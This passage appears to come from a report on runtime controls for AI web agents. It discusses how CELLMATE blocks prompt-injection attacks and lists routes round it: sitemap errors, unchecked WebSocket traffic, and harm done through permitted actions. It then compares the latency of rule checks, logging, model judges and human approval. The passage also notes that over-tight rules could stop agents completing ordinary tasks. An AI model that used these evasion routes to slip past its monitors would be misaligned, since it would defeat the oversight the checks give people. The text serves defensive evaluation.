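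Rewording an attack helps less against CELLMATE, because its enforcement doesn't depend on the model. The attacker would have to exploit a mistake in the sitemap, use a route that CELLMATE doesn't check (such as a WebSocket), or do harm with a permitted action. The 12 scripts tested none of these.

Meng and colleagues say that a proper benchmark would need an adaptive attack algorithm and many tasks across many websites, which they leave to future work. For a gate with fixed rules, such a test should give the attacker the policy and allow another attempt after each refusal. It should also measure harm from the website's own records. The test should repeat the ordinary tasks too, because a defender could otherwise win by tightening the rules until the agent can't complete any task.

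### Where the added time comes from

The delay depends mostly on whether the check needs a language model or a person.

| Part of the check | Measured time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating fixed rules | 0.01 to 0.02 ms | Several rules for one step in Arslan's tests |
| Creating an audit record | 0.02 ms, median | One action in Shah and Kathrotia's software, with no mention of a disk flush |
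| Checking a tool call through a local service | 8.3 ms, median | The whole AEGIS check, over 1,000 calls |
| Deciding and logging durably | 34 to 41 ms per step | The median for a completed loan in Janus, divided by its four steps |
| Checking web requests in the browser | 90 to 190 ms per page load | CELLMATE on GitLab, calculated from a series of 11 |
| Judging with a model | 241 to 420 tokens of output | Verdicts in Singh and Srinivasa's replay, which gives no times |
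| Waiting for a person | 16.3 to 38.6 s, median | Decisions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |

Rule evaluation takes almost no time. The durable logging figure comes from runs on a Mac that forced each entry to disk. It includes network delays between the parts of the system but not the time the gated agent spent waiting for the separate program's answer.

CELLMATE's figure comes from timing 11 page loads with no agent and no attacks. The loads took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds (7.25 per cent longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15 per cent longer) with 300 entries. The percentage increase would be smaller for a real agent, which spends most of its time waiting for its model.

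A judge's verdict would take 2.4 to 4.2 seconds at an assumed 100 tokens per second. The delay may be worthwhile for questions that fixed rules can't settle. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, fixed checks found 110 of 120 planted faults, and adding model-based checks raised this to 118. The fixed checks missed only cases where a summary dropped one of the user's restrictions through paraphrase. Neither arrangement raised any false alarms in 120 harmless runs.

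Suppose the keyboard task takes 40 actions and the agent's model needs 10 seconds for each, or 400 seconds in total. Deciding on and logging each action in 40 milliseconds adds 1.6 seconds. CELLMATE adds up to 7.6 seconds if every action loads a page. A judge that takes 3 seconds per action adds two minutes. If a person takes 33 seconds over each approval, asking about every action adds 22 minutes, while asking only about the order adds 33 seconds.
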